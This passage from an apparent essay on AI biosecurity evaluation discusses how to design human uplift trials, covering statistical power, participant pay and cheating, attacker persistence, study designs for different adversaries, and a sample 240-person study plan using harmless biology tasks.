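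*Principles and Guidelines* recommends planning for a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and using a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a trial would need about 435 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35. Comparing the uplift of skilled and unskilled users would take about four times as many people, or 1,740, over three times the size of Amazon's trial.

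The strict threshold is a poor fit for safety decisions because it guards against false claims that AI has an effect, whereas a developer should worry more about missing a real one. With 75 people in each arm, about the size of Active Site's trial, researchers would detect an effect of half a standard deviation about 86% of the time at the usual threshold and 60% at the stricter one. The guidelines also advise treating p-values as graded evidence, which would let a developer act on a weaker result. The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to follow the guidelines and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

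The easiest improvement is to report study conditions more fully. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state what training in AI participants had received, how experienced they were, which models they used, and whether safeguards and extra tools were active. Evaluators should also report how much time participants had. One of Paskov's interviewees complained about reading developers' reports and still having to ask, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

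### Paying people to persist

An attacker may spend months on a problem that a paid participant would drop after an afternoon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants an hourly rate that matches their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Hourly pay on its own mainly rewards attendance. A bonus for completing the whole task gives little incentive if hardly anyone completes it. At a 5% success rate, a $1,000 bonus is worth $50 on average, or about 32 cents for each hour of a trial as long as Active Site's. Milestone bonuses work better because most people can reach the first few.

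In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. In 47 of them, researchers offered both base pay and a bonus, but usually didn't explain the amount. Kaur and colleagues recommend first deciding which behaviour the pay should encourage, and recording the reasons for the scheme. In a misuse trial, trying again after a failure is the most important behaviour, so a bonus for a serious second attempt may be more useful than one for speed.

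Bonuses can also affect the two arms differently. If AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%, a $1,000 bonus is worth $150 on average to someone with AI and $50 to someone without it. The treatment arm then has more reason to work hard, and some of the measured uplift will come from effort. Better odds might also encourage a half-hearted attacker, but a determined one would work hard regardless. Logging active hours, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, at least shows whether the arms differed in effort.

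Researchers can use pay to imitate an attacker's motivation only within ethical limits. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns against pay that coerces people or makes them feel indebted to the researchers. High pay may also attract people who mainly want the money and so approach the task differently. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group access to the AI system after a study, but this is suitable for a coding assistant, not for a model without safeguards.

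Larger bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note this trade-off, and one of their interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial because participants can get a chatbot much more easily than a trial drug. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring and keeping the two arms apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the study in which participants could admit to cheating without penalty, which would work only if they kept their bonuses.

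Some interviewees proposed removing people who broke the rules, but removing them can bias the result. In an invented trial, each arm has 100 people. Twenty are highly motivated and would succeed 40% of the time without AI, while the other 80 would succeed 10% of the time. AI raises everyone's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the treatment arm succeeds 36% of the time. Ten of the motivated controls secretly use a chatbot, which raises the control arm's success rate from 16% to 18%.

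| How the researchers treat the ten who cheated | Measured uplift (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep them as controls | 18.0 |
| Remove them | 22.7 |
| Keep them, then divide by the difference in AI use (0.9) | 20.0 |

If the analysis includes control participants who cheated, AI looks slightly less helpful than it is. Excluding them makes AI look more helpful than it is, because the control arm loses some of its best people while the treatment arm keeps their equivalents. The correction in the last row is exact in this example because AI helps everyone equally. It also requires knowing how many people cheated, so a genuine amnesty for those who admit it is more useful than a strict penalty.

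### The group-size rule

In their paper on skill-based uplift, Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory propose basing the size of a trial on the adversary's persistence. The number of people in the treatment group should be about 1 divided by the chance that the adversary would give up on the AI system after a recent failure. For an adversary with a 1% chance of giving up, that is 1/0.01, or 100 people. Their reason is that the trial needs to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

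A group of 100 is too small to detect rare successes reliably. If each person has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 people. If nobody in a group of 100 succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 3%.

One success also wouldn't show uplift, because the participant might have succeeded without AI. With 100 people in each arm and no successes among the controls, the treatment arm would need six successes to reach the usual two-sided threshold for significance.

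The rule's main weakness is that giving up and succeeding are different things. An attacker who gives up after 1% of failures makes about 100 attempts on average if none works, and 100 participants who try once each make the same number. This may be the best argument for the rule. But the attacker's own chance of success depends on both quantities. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker gives up after a failure with probability *q*, the chance of eventually succeeding is

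*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If both are 1%, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time. A trial that gives each participant one attempt would measure a 1% success rate for the same task and skill.

Persistence also changes the uplift. In the next table, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time with AI and 2% without it.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Succeed with AI | Succeed without AI | Uplift (points) |
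|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 6% | 9 |
| 5% | 51% | 29% | 22 |
| 1% | 84% | 67% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 3 |

If volunteers give up after 30% of failures, a trial will understate the uplift for a moderately persistent attacker and overstate it for an extremely persistent one, who would probably succeed without AI. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but people learn from failure or repeat the same mistake, as many did with the wrong plan for Active Site's cloning task. Researchers could replace some of these assumptions with data by recording how often participants try again and how often the second attempt works.

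Romero-Severson and colleagues present the rule only as a starting point. They doubt that formal hypothesis tests suit uplift studies, because people vary so much, and would prefer detailed records of how participants work. In their pilot, ten laboratory employees with no experience of biology lab work attempted a harmless procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

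By observing participants, the researchers learned things that these totals could not show, such as how participants became confused when an earlier version of ChatGPT described buttons that the equipment didn't have. Still, Anthropic has compared uplift with numerical limits when choosing safeguards, and a description of how people worked can't establish whether a model's uplift exceeds such a limit.

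### Designs for different adversaries

No single study design covers lone attackers, organised groups and states, and Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. They expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that information with their members' skills and equipment. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a small improvement could have greater consequences.

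| Design | Adversary it represents | Bias that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups stratified by tool proficiency | People who already use AI well, and those who don't | An inaccurate skill test hides the difference | About four times the sample to compare groups |
| Coached arm | Someone with a skilled adviser | The coach may supply knowledge or ideas | Coaches, and a coached control group |
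| Expert operator paired with a novice | A small group with one AI specialist | The operator may be good at the task even without AI | Two people for each result |
| Teams | An organised group | One strong member can decide a team's result | Three or more people for each result |
| Practice until skill levels off | A patient attacker | Impatient people leave, and practice teaches the subject | Weeks of paid practice |
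| Several time budgets | Attackers with a weekend, a week or a month | People pace themselves to the final deadline | Longer sessions or more groups |
| Model alone | Someone who leaves the work to an agent | Misses what a person can add | Engineers' time, but no participants |

Stratifying participants by skill depends on a good skill test. Suppose one person in five is skilled and gains 40 points from AI, while the others gain nothing. If a test passes 80% of skilled people and 20% of the rest, only half of the "skilled" group will be skilled. The group's measured uplift will then be 20 points. The test should measure performance, such as catching a model's mistakes in an unfamiliar subject, instead of asking people how often they use chatbots.

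A coached arm needs more than one comparison group. If coached AI users succeed 50% of the time and uncoached controls 20%, the 30-point gap combines two effects. Adding a coached control group and an uncoached AI group separates them:

| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coach | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Coach | 24% | 50% | 26 |

In this invented example, coaching alone adds 4 points, and AI adds much more for people with a coach. Coaches should know the tools but not the subject, and researchers should record their advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues offered expert help, sometimes with writing prompts, to anyone in either group who got stuck. This let them observe more of the procedure, but it also made it harder to tell what people could do without AI, because some of the control group's success may have come from the experts.

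An expert operator goes further than a coach by using the model directly. RAND's black team and Anthropic's "power-users" came close to this design, but neither had matching groups without AI. The design is expensive because the control pairs also need operators. A study with 60 pairs needs 120 people, half of them with a scarce skill.

Teams can include a skilled user without special recruitment. If one person in ten is skilled, 27% of randomly formed teams of three will have at least one skilled member. But researchers have to calculate the margin of error from the number of teams, not people, so 150 participants provide only 50 results. Teams also disagree and lose time coordinating, as real groups do, though strangers who meet for a study probably lose more time than people who have planned together for months.

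The most direct way to answer the learning-curve objection to METR's trial is to have all participants practice before random assignment until further practice no longer improves their scores. Twenty more hours of practice for all 153 people in Active Site's trial, at an assumed $30 an hour, would have added only about $92,000 in wages to a trial that cost $1.9 million. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports that trial, suggests stronger and more frequent training. A plateau can be misleading, though, because people may stop improving with their current habits and then improve again when somebody shows them a better method. A new model can also make part of the practice obsolete.

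Researchers can study several time budgets in a single long session by scoring everyone's work at fixed points, as Scale AI did. Randomly assigning some participants a short deadline would show how much the others had paced themselves.

Running the model alone takes few enough resources that every study can include it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, this showed that novices were not using all of the models' ability.

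### Over-trained participants and experts

A novice with 40 hours of coaching, an unrestricted model and free materials may not resemble any real attacker. Someone who can learn the tools that well might also have learned some biology, and someone with access to coaches might have recruited a biologist instead. If a trial with such participants found large uplift, a developer could restrict a model to guard against a kind of attacker that doesn't exist.

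Still, a negative result from highly trained people is useful, because if they gain little despite their advantages, ordinary users probably gain little too, at least from the same model over the same period. If the result is positive, researchers should also ask how many attackers could acquire that skill. That number may change within a year, since public chatbots are cheap to practice with and good methods spread. Studying a trained group alongside an ordinary one gives an estimate of the present risk and a warning of how it might grow.

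There are also reasons to study experts in the subject itself. A model that is too unreliable for novices may already help experts, so trials with experts could provide an earlier warning. Some past attackers were also trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

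Novices may still pose the greater risk because there are far more of them. If they outnumber specialists by 1,000 to one and are equally likely to want to cause harm, raising each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds as many expected successes as raising each specialist's by 10 points. No trial could detect a gain as small as 0.01 points, so a null result with novices can't settle which group poses the greater risk. The calculation leaves out how much harm each success would cause.

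Luca Righetti explains in an essay for METR that expert trials are harder to run because teams of experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. He recommends starting pilot studies now. Experts also differ greatly in ability, so it makes sense to have each expert do one task with AI and a different one without it, in random order, and compare the results. However, the most skilled AI users may refuse to do the task without AI.

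People with some university biology and strong AI skills are a practical group to study between these extremes. They are easier to recruit than specialists, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic training may gain more than complete novices.

### A plan for one study

The following plan would measure how much a current model helps such people plan and troubleshoot harmless biology work at a computer. It would not test laboratory skill. The numbers are suggestions. The task and scoring would need a pilot first, especially since Active Site's pilots predicted success rates badly.

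Researchers would recruit 240 people who have taken university biology courses but have no professional experience in the subject of the task. Before the study, they would record each participant's education, experience with AI and score on a sample task. They would pay participants by the hour, with bonuses for reaching milestones and for making serious further attempts after a failure.

Before the trial, researchers could give every participant 20 hours of AI instruction and practice over two weeks, using subjects other than biology. The training would cover checking answers, comparing models, using files and images, and deciding when to search the web, and it would end with a practical test. Researchers would then divide participants at the median score and randomly assign half of each group to AI plus the internet and the other half to the internet alone.

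**Working time and checkpoints.** The study would give participants 40 hours over four weeks, keep the model versions fixed, and score the work after 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours. It would divide the task into stages, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, and give people who fail a stage a correct starting point for the next one. It would also record who completed every stage without this help, because the success rates for each stage don't show this. If half of the participants succeed at each of three stages, anywhere from none to half of them could complete the whole task, depending on whether the same people succeed each time.

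With 120 people in each arm and 20% of controls succeeding, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 16 percentage points at the usual significance threshold. Among the more proficient half, with 60 people in each arm, it could detect about 23 points. The trial would be too small to compare the two halves reliably. At $30 an hour, wages for all 60 hours would total $432,000, excluding bonuses, staff and grading. Righetti thinks cost is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial, especially good operations staff.

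Studies should compare participants' results with at least 20 runs of the model alone on the same task, with the same tools. They should give both arms monitored laptops and offer participants an amnesty at the end. Graders should not know which arm produced the work.

Researchers should publish the skill test scores for each arm, the content of the onboarding, and the uplift with its margin of error at every checkpoint, both for the whole sample and separately for the more and less proficient halves. They should also report active hours, AI use, admitted cheating, and how often people tried again after failing. They should describe the best results individually, including who or what supplied the important ideas, and give sensitive details only to an independent reviewer. Before the trial starts, the developer should state which results among the more proficient half would make it strengthen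 its safeguards, and it should already have those safeguards ready to use.
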